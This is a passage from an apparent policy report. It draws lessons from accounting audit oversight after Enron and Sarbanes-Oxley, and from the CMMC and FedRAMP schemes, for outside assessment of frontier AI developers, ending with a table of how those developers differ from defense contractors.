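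The accounting profession's self-supervision had produced no warning. Firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and about a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that Deloitte had given it a clean review. Andersen's staff had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but Andersen's clients had left long before.

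Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the act put much tighter rules on the relationship. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors hires the auditors, instead of the executives whose accounts they check, and the lead partner must be replaced after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and interview the audit team. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

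Mandatory fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, which spends about $400 million a year, roughly 80 times the Cyber AB's income.

Twenty years of inspections have improved audits but not made them reliable. In 2024 inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, down from 46 percent the year before. At the four largest firms the figure was 20 percent. These rates don't apply to all audits, because the board tends to pick risky ones to inspect, and an opinion without enough evidence can still be correct. The best evidence that inspection itself helps is a 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux, which compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that let the board's inspectors in with those in countries that kept them out. The auditors who could be inspected were more likely to report weaknesses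 and doubts about a client's survival.

Inspection also has side effects that any AI scheme would have to expect. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act, although those firms had on average done poorer work. Firms also look for ways around inspection. KPMG hired people from the board, obtained the board's confidential list of planned inspections, and went back over some of the audits on it. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. FedRAMP and CMMC assessors would have the same reason to want such a list if anyone inspected them as closely.

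Small companies objected to the Act's costs in almost the same way that small contractors objected to CMMC's. The Act called for two reports on the internal controls behind a company's accounts, one by its managers and one by its auditor. Regulators postponed the auditor's report for small companies several times, and in 2010 Congress exempted those with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares. Managers at those companies still had to assess their own controls, as defense contractors did after CMMC was suspended.

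GAO reported in 2013 that exempt companies had generally corrected their published accounts more often than companies whose auditors checked their controls. Small companies may make more mistakes anyway, so the comparison is weak evidence that the exemption was the cause. In 2017, Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but that the weaknesses some of them failed to disclose cost them more than that in lost earnings. Nobody has made an equivalent estimate for cybersecurity, but this one suggests that the money saved by dropping an outside check is a poor guide to the net cost of dropping it.

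Auditing avoided CMMC's shortage of assessors because the United States already had a large accounting profession with detailed standards in 2002, and the new board had only to supervise it. But auditing had too few large firms. After Andersen collapsed, only four could audit the biggest companies. When prosecutors caught KPMG selling illegal tax shelters, they settled with it in 2005 instead of putting it on trial, and many observers concluded that the government could not risk losing another firm. AI evaluation starts with even fewer organizations relative to the work, so a regulator might be unable to expel a bad one.

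### How frontier developers differ from defense contractors

The three schemes support some of CMMC's lessons, but they all assess companies or products unlike a frontier developer. Six differences matter most when applying the contractors' experience to AI.

| Difference | Defense contractors | Frontier developers | Effect on assessing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 76,600 expected to need an outside assessment | A handful of large ones | Easier |
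| Size of firms | About three-quarters are small businesses | The strictest laws start at $500 million in revenue | Easier to pay for, harder to enforce |
| Main buyer | The Defense Department, which can refuse a contract | None; customers all over the world | Harder |
| Standard | 110 requirements with 320 things to check | None agreed for how models behave | Harder |
| Pace of change | A network that changes gradually | New models several times a year | Harder |
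| Who suffers from a failure | Mainly the department that wrote the rules | Possibly people with no link to the developer | Harder |

There are so few developers that one public team could inspect them all every year, as the audit board does with the largest accounting firms. But with only, say, five developers to compare, the team would learn what good practice looks like more slowly than notified bodies, which have handled tens of thousands of applications and know what a normal file contains.

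AI developers can easily afford an audit, but their size also helps them resist one, whereas no machine shop could wear down its assessors for five years. FedRAMP's reviewers faced a company with far more staff and money than they had, and customers inside the government argued on its side. ProPublica sees the same risk in the cheap introductory deals through which federal agencies now buy AI tools, because agencies that come to depend on a product can no longer turn it down.

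AI developers don't depend on one dominant buyer, so they don't face the penalty that made CMMC matter to contractors. A developer that the Pentagon rejects can still sell to everyone else. Device makers and listed companies don't have a dominant buyer either, but their assessments have force because the law bars them from the market without one. No American law requires an outside assessment before an AI model is released. Even if AI had a powerful buyer, that buyer might want things other than safety. The Next Web reported in October that the Pentagon's 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk grew out of the company's request for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

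The lack of a standard is a greater obstacle than the lack of a buyer, because a law can create a penalty much faster than experts can agree on what to measure. Auditors have worked from written accounting rules for generations, and inspectors still fault many of their audits. Assessors who judge a model's behavior without such rules will disagree more often, and a developer that dislikes a finding will have better grounds to dispute it.

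Speed makes this worse, though FedRAMP has a partial solution. It is moving toward letting cloud companies change their products without asking first, as long as they tell their customers and keep sending up-to-date security data. The same approach could work for the systems that protect a developer's models, but not for tests of the models' abilities.

The last difference is who has a reason to insist on a strict assessor. When a contractor leaks a drawing, the damage falls on the department, which wrote the rules and can enforce them. The victims of a stolen or misused model might never have dealt with its developer, so they could not have demanded an assessment beforehand. PIP's patients and Enron's investors were in a similar position, though they had at least received the implant or bought the shares. Governments eventually acted for them, but only after the harm was done.
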